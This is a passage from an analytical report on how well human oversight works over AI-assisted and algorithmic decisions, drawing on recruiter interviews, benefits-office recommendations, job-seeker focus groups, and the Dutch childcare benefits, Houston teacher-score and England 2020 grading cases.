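| Senior recruitment specialist | "I still feel I'm in control" | Moves the 15% of candidates approved by an AI agent to interview "almost blindly" |
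| Talent acquisition specialist | The tool is "basically like a filter" | Doesn't feel the need to double-check whom it filters out |

Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" because it shapes a decision before anyone thinks they are making one. The director's team once used AI-written scoring criteria without checking them properly, and the seventh item, which should not have been there, led to inappropriate rankings. Recruiters who judged each candidate before seeing the software's score, a remedy tested in experiments, would still have applied the faulty item. An audit log of every score and override might not reveal the error either, unless it also recorded where the criteria came from.

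Summaries can have a similar effect. One recruiter passes AI summaries of interviews to hiring managers, who can consult the transcripts but very rarely do. In the field studies, reviewers did well when they had information the software lacked, such as details from a phone call about a child. A manager who knows the interview only through an AI summary loses much of that advantage.

Some of the paper's examples are less worrying than others. One recruiter insisted that an interview tool made no decisions, but used it to find everything a candidate had said about pay. This is closer to searching a document, and the recruiter can check the answer against the transcript. The software's influence is a bigger problem when it is used to select what matters and nobody looks at what it left out.

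Recruiters often had little choice about using AI. Some had instructions from their company to use it, and others felt they needed it to cope with the many applications that candidates produce with chatbots. Several had become suspicious of CVs that matched the job too well. The language models that Xu and colleagues tested preferred AI-written CVs, so using a chatbot might help an applicant get past the ranking but put off the recruiter.

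Some recruiters responded by relying more on gut feeling and on whether a candidate would suit the company's culture. Surati and colleagues warn that this could bring back the biases that recruiters hoped AI would remove. By contrast, one chief executive reconsidered an applicant after ChatGPT shortlisted her and she did well in take-home tests. The chief executive had not wanted to hire her because somebody on the team knew her.

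Relying on AI may also weaken the skills that human review needs. The chief executive compared reading CVs by hand to reading a book and didn't want to do it. A recruiter with one year's experience was trying to become less dependent on ChatGPT in case she lost access to it. Others had learned new skills from AI, including writing spreadsheet formulas, but that skill doesn't help a reviewer recognise a good candidate with a bad score.

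These interviews show how AI can influence a decision without the recruiter noticing, but not how often it does. The researchers messaged 560 people to recruit 19 of the participants, and those who agreed may differ from those who didn't. Three participants withheld some details because of company policy. The researchers relied on participants' memories and did not check whether the resulting decisions were good. Their suggestion that AI leads to poorer hires and higher staff turnover depends largely on one recruiter's account.

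### What benefits caseworkers need

The recruiters' problem was partly that nobody had designed their jobs around checking AI. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, describe what such a job would require in American public benefits offices. They wrote the report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties organisation, and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub. They drew on existing research and a workshop with officials, advocates, experts and people who receive benefits, but did not survey caseworkers. Their main recommendations for staff who review individual decisions are:

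- **Time.** The agency should add staff and reviewing time as the number of automated decisions grows, and should not reward people for speed.
- **Clear authority.** Caseworkers should know whether they can replace the result or only adjust it by a certain margin.
- **The original information.** They should see what the claimant submitted as well as the software's interpretation of it.
- **A judgement of their own.** The agency should experiment with showing the software's advice only after the caseworker has formed a view.
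- **Knowledge of the system's faults.** Staff should know about common errors, how confident the system is in each result and how well it works for different groups.

Access to the original information may be the most useful of these. Allegheny's staff could notice that a score was too low because they could still see the correct records.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also want agencies to track overrides and investigate if the rate suddenly drops. This is sensible, because the override rate means little without a comparison. If caseworkers changed 12% of results in March and 2% in April, with the same software and similar claims, the cause might be a new target or a difficult override form.

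Some faults need to be corrected above the caseworker's level. If a system regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need, a good caseworker could correct each result, but claimants with a less experienced caseworker would go without care. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want senior staff to change the system itself. They also want claimants to take part in oversight, since a person can tell at once when the software has matched their name to someone else's record.

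Their boldest proposal is that an agency that can't review decisions in time should consider presuming that claimants qualify. The agency, rather than claimants, would then bear the consequences of understaffing, which would give it a reason to hire reviewers. This would not work for a ranking with a fixed number of places, because an employer with 400 interviews to offer can't presume that all 10,000 applicants qualify for one.

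The recommendations are plausible, but the evidence for them is uneven. The report cites Green's paper for the claim that human oversight improves outcomes, although Green mainly argued that people often fail to provide the oversight that policies call for. Elsewhere, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that people struggle to use algorithmic advice even with training, and that research does not yet show which methods work best in benefits offices or what the training should contain. They therefore advise agencies to keep testing whether their reviewers help.

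### What job seekers consider fair

The ICO commissioned Revealing Reality's *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* (2025) to find out what applicants think. The research agency held four online focus groups with 33 people who had recently applied for jobs. It deliberately included many people from groups that biased tools might harm, and chose one focus group partly for its members' negative views of automation. The results show the range of opinions and the reasons behind them, but percentages from such a sample would mean little.

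Most participants accepted software that checked basic requirements, and some did not think of this as automated decision-making. Participants worried more about tools that searched for keywords or scored people's performance in games. One graduate had to inflate virtual balloons and could not see what this measured. Everyone reacted badly to the idea of a fully automated process, and almost everyone wanted a human to make the final decision.

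Participants' confidence in humans was mostly intuitive. They said that people have common sense and can recognise a strong candidate who meets five requirements out of six, but Revealing Reality found that they had few other reasons. Some disagreed, recalling biased managers and arguing that software would at least be consistent, but most assumed that humans decide better. The ICO therefore overstated how far participants agreed when it summarised the research as showing that people accept automation can make choices fairer and less biased, although it also reported their concerns.

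One participant who applied for more senior jobs was relaxed about software rejecting a few of the better applicants for junior jobs, because the employer would still have ten who could do the work. This is reasonable for an employer with more good applicants than jobs, but it doesn't help the applicants who were rejected.

Participants also wanted to know, before applying, whether an employer used automated decisions and what the tool measured. None could remember seeing such information. Yet many admitted that they probably wouldn't look for it and don't read privacy policies when they apply. A short message on the application page might therefore reach more people than a longer policy behind a link. A minority worried that too much detail would help people who are good at manipulating the system.

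### Seeming fair and correcting errors

The focus groups asked people to discuss possible processes. They did not compare people's reactions to the same rejection with and without a human review, an explanation or a right to appeal, so they can't show how much each safeguard changes people's sense of fairness. An employer could test this by varying its rejection emails at random and asking applicants to rate the process. It would need different measurements to find out whether the safeguards corrected mistakes:

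| Safeguard | Test of whether it seems fairer | Test of whether it corrects errors |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Applicants rate the process with and without it | Reviewers fix more planted errors than they create |
| Explanation | Applicants rate rejections with and without reasons | More people with wrong data in their files notice the mistake |
| Appeal | Applicants rate the process with and without a right to appeal, including those who lose | A larger share of all wrong rejections change |

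A safeguard's effect on how fairly applicants feel treated can differ greatly from its effect on mistakes. If every rejection email says a member of staff considered the application, applicants may feel better treated even if that person only glanced at a red score. If the employer instead reads a random sample of 200 rejected files and finds 15 suitable people, it corrects mistakes, but nobody outside the sample will feel that the process has become fairer.

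Feeling fairly treated has value even when the decision stays the same. An applicant who understands a rejection may accept it more easily and be willing to apply again. Perceived fairness can also hide errors, because someone who believes a person read their application carefully has less reason to challenge the result. An employer that starts mentioning human review in its emails might therefore receive fewer complaints, even if its reviewers catch no more mistakes.

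## Case reports from childcare benefits, teacher evaluation and school grading

In August 2020, English pupils overturned a faulty system for awarding grades after only four days of protest. Dutch parents and Houston teachers spent years fighting faulty systems for childcare benefits and teacher evaluation.

Inquiries, court rulings and regulators' reports describe these cases in detail. The Dutch tax office used a model that learned from past applications, while Houston's teacher scores and England's grades came from statistical formulas rather than modern AI. The lessons about procedure may still apply to modern AI, because the safeguards failed for reasons that had little to do with the type of software. Reviewers did not know why they had been given a case, nobody could recalculate a score, and the appeal rules excluded the most common complaint. Modern AI could make scores even harder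 to recalculate, since a language model may score the same case differently each time.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and checks their entitlement later, so parents may have to pay money back. In 2013, the tax office's benefits department began using a risk model to choose applications for manual checks. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (July 2020), a report by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), reconstructs how the model worked.

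The model compared each application with examples of correct and incorrect ones, using a few dozen indicators such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery. It scored each application from 0 to 1 and ranked them by risk. According to one account, staff checked the 100 highest-scoring applications each month. According to another, they aimed to check everything above 0.8 and then the next highest.

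On paper, parents had two strong safeguards. An employee reviewed every selected application before the department decided on it. Parents could also object to the decision and then go to court. Because of the manual review, the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) concluded that the GDPR's restrictions on solely automated decisions did not apply to the model.

The reviewers could not see which indicators had produced a score, and the tax office confirmed that they did not know why the system had selected a case. They could compare an application with its supporting documents but could not tell whether the applicant's nationality had contributed to its selection. Meanwhile, the department could hold back the payment and usually asked the parent for evidence.

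Parents often did not know what the evidence was supposed to prove. When they asked which information was wrong or missing, the tax office consistently refused to explain, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021). Staff who worked from the model's list could not have explained the selection even if they had wanted to.

In 2017, the Dutch National Ombudsman criticised the tax office's benefits department for its treatment of 232 families whose payments it had stopped during a fraud investigation into their childcare agency. The families then waited far too long for decisions on their objections. Parents who went to court often lost there too, because the judges applied the same strict reading of the law as the tax office.

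### Harm from the model, the law and the investigators

One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. Being foreign raised the score, but not by enough to trigger a check on its own. Nationality can affect entitlement, because foreign parents must be living in the country lawfully. The AP pointed out that the department could have tested for that directly, for instance by checking for a valid residence permit. Instead, the model could give a Belgian living in Utrecht a higher score than a Dutch neighbour with the same right to the benefit. The AP found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

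The department had already removed the indicator in October 2018, which ended the discrimination. It did so only because a routine accuracy check during retraining showed that the indicator no longer helped to predict errors.

The model was one of several causes of the affair:

| Cause | What happened to parents | Would a fair and accurate model have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | Foreign applicants were more likely to face a check and a delayed payment | Yes |
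| Strict law | Parents had to repay a whole year's benefit over a small shortfall | No |
| Human investigators | Whole groups came under suspicion because of their childcare agency or nationality | No |

Under the strict reading of the law, a parent who had not paid the full personal share of the costs lost the entire benefit. Suppose childcare cost €10,000, the state paid €9,000, and the parent paid only €800 of the remaining €1,000. A proportionate rule that covered 90% of what the nursery actually received would reclaim €180, but the tax office would reclaim the full €9,000, even if a model had correctly detected the missing €200. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, supported this approach until October 2019.

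The investigators belonged to a separate team that looked for organised fraud, often by following up tips about childcare agencies. The tax office told the Dutch data protection authority (AP) that the model did not select these cases, although investigators sometimes looked up the scores of people already under suspicion. In January 2014, after a tip about incorrect tax deductions by 120 to 150 people, staff requested data on everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had recently applied for a benefit, including 6,047 applicants for childcare benefit. They found no clear link between nationality and misuse, and the AP never learned why they had searched so widely.

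A rough calculation also suggests that the model played a limited part. If staff checked 100 applications a month, they checked about 3,100 in the 31 months for which the AP has documents on the nationality indicator. Over the whole period from 2013, they would have checked about 7,000, and some of those checks must have found real errors or ended with a normal payment. The number of people who have received compensation is much higher, at 44,000. This comparison is loose, because staff may have checked more applications in some months and the department also had other ways of selecting people.

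### Tip-offs, denials and deleted files

In April 2017, an informant told the AP that the department kept lists of Dutch applicants' second nationalities and probably checked foreigners more often. The tax office replied in July that it had no such data and did not select people by nationality. Almost two years later, the head of the benefits department admitted that this answer had been incorrect or incomplete.

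Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, had also warned in an internal memo in March 2017 that the office had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the memo. The affair became public in 2018, and journalists and MPs continued to pursue it. DutchNews' *Tax office accused of racial profiling in daycare fraud investigations* (2019) reports that MPs demanded answers after RTL Nieuws and Trouw reported on the AP's investigation.

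Poor records limited what the AP could establish. The tax office said it had used the nationality indicator since 2013, but it had no documentation of the model's training before March 2016. An employee had deleted his searches of applicants by nationality, citing privacy rules. The AP therefore could not find out whether the searches had taken place every month, as planned, or what staff had done with the results. Another employee found one surviving spreadsheet among his own files.

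### Dutch compensation in 2026

The AP fined the finance ministry €2.75 million (AP, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). A later fine of €3.7 million concerned a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, which was separate from the risk model (DutchNews, *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist*, 2022). The cabinet decided in 2020 to compensate the parents and resigned over the affair in January 2021.

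Nearly six years later, the work is unfinished. Officials have completed almost all the full assessments of parents' cases, according to a government letter in 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). Many parents also claim for further losses, and the government wants to make an offer to everyone entitled to one by the end of 2027. Palmen, now the minister responsible for compensation, has warned that the government may miss this target. Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the foundation central to these claims completes about 300 a month but needs to complete at least 675.

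Courts are still ruling on the childcare benefits cases. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, as Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports. Some parents are still trying to learn what the state recorded about them, and the same day the Council of State ordered the benefits service to give more information in cases where parents suspect that it wrongly labelled them as having acted with intent or gross negligence (Raad van State's *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie* (2026)).

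A week later, the Council of State considered overdue decisions on claims for actual losses. It could not determine a realistic deadline and will keep giving the service two weeks to decide, according to Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026).

The compensation scheme may also have paid people it should not have. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 people compensated were not victims. They received €30,000 or more because the tax office appeared to have stopped their benefit without sending a letter that gave them a chance to respond. Records of such letters existed, but senior officials and ministers blocked their use. Government auditors have since confirmed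 that the records are accurate. The ministry said that nobody could give a reliable number without reassessing every file.

The officials' reluctance is understandable, since the state had spent years disbelieving these parents. Believing them by default spared many another ordeal. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that it also brought in thousands of extra cases, which slowed help for the real victims. The ministry will not reclaim the compensation it paid wrongly.

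### Houston's teacher scores

Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers partly by their pupils' progress in standardised tests. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, from the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, describes the method. Software from the company SAS compared the average progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. The result placed the teacher in one of five bands, the lowest of which, "well below" average, covered scores below −2. A teacher with a score of −2.01 was therefore placed in a lower band than one with −1.99, although an expert for the teachers saw no meaningful difference between them.

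For two years, the scores made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district also aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and by the third year a quarter of those teachers were leaving annually.

A teacher facing dismissal was formally entitled to a hearing before an examiner, to a representative, and to present evidence and cross-examine witnesses. The district argued that the examiner was free to ignore the score, but the judge found this hard to believe given the district's own targets. Few teachers may have reached a hearing. The union identified 12 members whose contracts the district had moved to end over low scores, and all of them resigned, retired or moved to another post before any dismissal proceedings.

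Teachers who did get a hearing could not have checked their scores, because SAS kept its formulas and code secret, even from the district. The district neither verified the scores nor paid anyone else to do so. The union's expert had far more access than any teacher but still could not reproduce the scores.

The district admitted that mistakes could happen but told teachers that it would not recalculate one person's score. It would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change every other teacher's result. An invented example with five teachers shows why correcting one score can change the others. Each score is the teacher's progress figure minus the group's average, with a standard error of 1. The district discovers that it recorded teacher E's figure as 8.5 instead of 4.5.

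| Teacher | Progress | Score with the mistake (average 6.0) | Score after correction (average 5.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | −2.5 | −1.7 |
| B | 5.0 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| C | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| D | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| E | 8.5, corrected to 4.5 | 2.5 | −0.7 |

Teacher A leaves the lowest band even though A's own data has not changed. The judge called this "house-of-cards fragility" and concluded that no teacher could verify a score without the data behind every other teacher's score.

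The effect is smaller in larger groups. Among 5,000 teachers, the same correction would move the average by only 0.0008, which would matter only to someone almost exactly on a boundary. A fault that affected hundreds of scores would be a much bigger problem, and a correction involving colleagues who taught the same pupils might be too. The judge did not estimate how many ratings were wrong, and nobody outside SAS could have done so because the formulas were secret.

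The ruling relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over a drug test. The laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, so the controllers could not get them retested, and an appeal court overturned the dismissals. The Houston judge reasoned that teachers likewise needed a way to test their scores. If a public body's secret algorithm made that impossible, the remedy was to end the policy without forcing the company to reveal its secrets.

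The victory was narrow. The judge allowed the claim that the procedure was unfair to go to trial, but he dismissed the other three. One of these was that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching. American constitutional law allows governments to use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' own experts had accepted that the scores were related to pupils' progress in tests.

The district stopped using the SAS scores in 2016 and settled before trial in October 2017, three years after the union sued on behalf of nine teachers (Education Week, 2017). According to the American Federation of Teachers, the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on such scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard. The teachers had asked the court to stop the practice and had not sought damages, so the ruling offered little to those who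 had already left.

### England's 2020 school grades

When the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, England cancelled its summer exams. For each subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have achieved and ranked the pupils from strongest to weakest. Ofqual, the exams regulator, expected the teachers' grades to be generous, so it used a formula to decide how many of each grade a school would get. It then assigned those grades to pupils in the order their teachers had ranked them.

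In Ofqual's published method, the share of pupils at a school who should receive grade *k* was, before some national adjustments:

*P*ₖ = *C*ₖ + *r*(*q*ₖ − *p*ₖ)

Here *C*ₖ is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in recent years, *q*ₖ is the share predicted from this year's pupils' earlier exam results, *p*ₖ is the share predicted from previous pupils' earlier results, and *r* is the proportion of this year's pupils with earlier results on file. Suppose 5% of a school's chemistry pupils usually get the top grade, *q*ₖ is 12%, *p*ₖ is 10%, and everyone has earlier results. The school's share is then 7%, or about one pupil in a class of 20. If the teacher thought four pupils deserved the top grade, three of them would not get it, however good their work was.

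Small classes had too little history to calculate grades from, so very small ones kept their teachers' grades and slightly larger ones got a mixture of teachers' and calculated grades. Private schools tend to have more small classes. According to Ofqual, the share of A-level entries with one of the top two grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at comprehensives.

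Ofqual tested the model on 2019 results, and it compared groups of pupils and found no sign of systematic bias. But the lack of bias across groups did not rule out unfair grades for exceptional pupils at schools with weak records. The 2019 tests had also shown that the model would often get a pupil's exact grade wrong, even with a ranking based on real exam marks.

The appeal rules left most of these pupils without a remedy. Pupils could not appeal to the exam board themselves. Their school could appeal if someone had used the wrong data or made a procedural mistake, or if it could show that its past results were a poor guide to that year's group. Pupils could not challenge the teacher's professional judgement of their grade or rank. A pupil who claimed to be better than the school's record had no ground for an individual appeal if the formula had worked as designed. Pupils could sit an exam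 in the autumn, but by then most university courses would have started.

Pupils received their A-level grades on 13 August. About 39% of the grades, or some 280,000, were lower than the ones their teachers had submitted. Protests began at once, and on 17 August the government and Ofqual gave every pupil the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher.

This was quick, but it did not give each pupil an accurate grade. It replaced the formula's errors with the teachers' errors, including their optimism. The share of A-level entries with one of the top two grades rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%. Pupils with cautious teachers lost out to those with generous ones. Some universities had already filled their courses by then, so the government lifted its limits on student numbers, and some pupils had to wait a year for their place.

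### How the faults came to light

| | Who exposed the fault | What they had to go on | Time to a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch benefits | An informant, the Ombudsman, a staff lawyer, journalists and MPs | Parents' files, leaks and incomplete records | About six years from the first stopped payments in the Ombudsman's case to the compensation decision |
| Houston | The union, its lawyers and its expert | Documents that the lawsuit forced the district to disclose | Three years from lawsuit to settlement |
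| England | Pupils, parents and schools | Two different grades for the same pupil | Four days |

The system's own safeguards did not expose the fault in any of these cases. Dutch reviewers handled the selected applications without learning about the nationality indicator, Houston did not audit its scores, and Ofqual checked for bias but found none that would have stopped the release of the results.

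English pupils had several advantages over Dutch parents. They all got their results on the same morning, and many could find out that their teacher had submitted a higher grade. Hundreds of thousands of families could see that they had the same problem, and they all faced a deadline because of university places. Scotland had abandoned a similar system two days before the English results. The Dutch parents received separate letters over several years, often had no explanation to compare with anyone else's, and faced the shame of a fraud accusation.

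The difference in speed probably had other causes besides visibility. Ofqual's database already held a replacement for every grade, and raising a grade cost the government little. Dutch officials had to assess debts, lost homes and broken families one by one. Three cases are too few to show how much each factor mattered.

An employer could give applicants some of the same advantages by announcing results on one date and telling each person the cut-off and their own score. It could also publish the number of complaints, so that someone with a strange result could see whether others had one too.

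### What case reports leave out

Case reports are useful for showing how one failure leads to another. In the Dutch affair, a reviewer who did not know why the model had selected a case could not tell the parent what to disprove, so the parent had little to put in an objection. An overturn rate or a bias audit would not reveal that sequence.

These case reports cannot show how often such failures happen, because they cover three scandals and don't count how many ranking systems are in use. They also don't show what happened in offices with similar arrangements and no scandal. Reviewers at other agencies may also not be told the reasons for a selection, but still catch most errors because they have more time or a less punishing law to apply. Finding out would require comparing agencies chosen for some reason other than their failures.

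Large disasters get more publicity than small mistakes and near misses. Amsterdam's Smart Check is unusual because outsiders learned about it even though the city abandoned it after a pilot, before full use. A working safeguard seldom leads to an inquiry, so a collection of case reports will make safeguards look worse than they are.

This selection of cases can also leave out failures that the people affected didn't notice. Dutch parents received a demand for repayment, Houston teachers received a rating and English pupils received a grade, so they all knew something had happened to them. Rejected job applicants often receive no such notice, so similar faults in hiring software may never lead to an inquiry.
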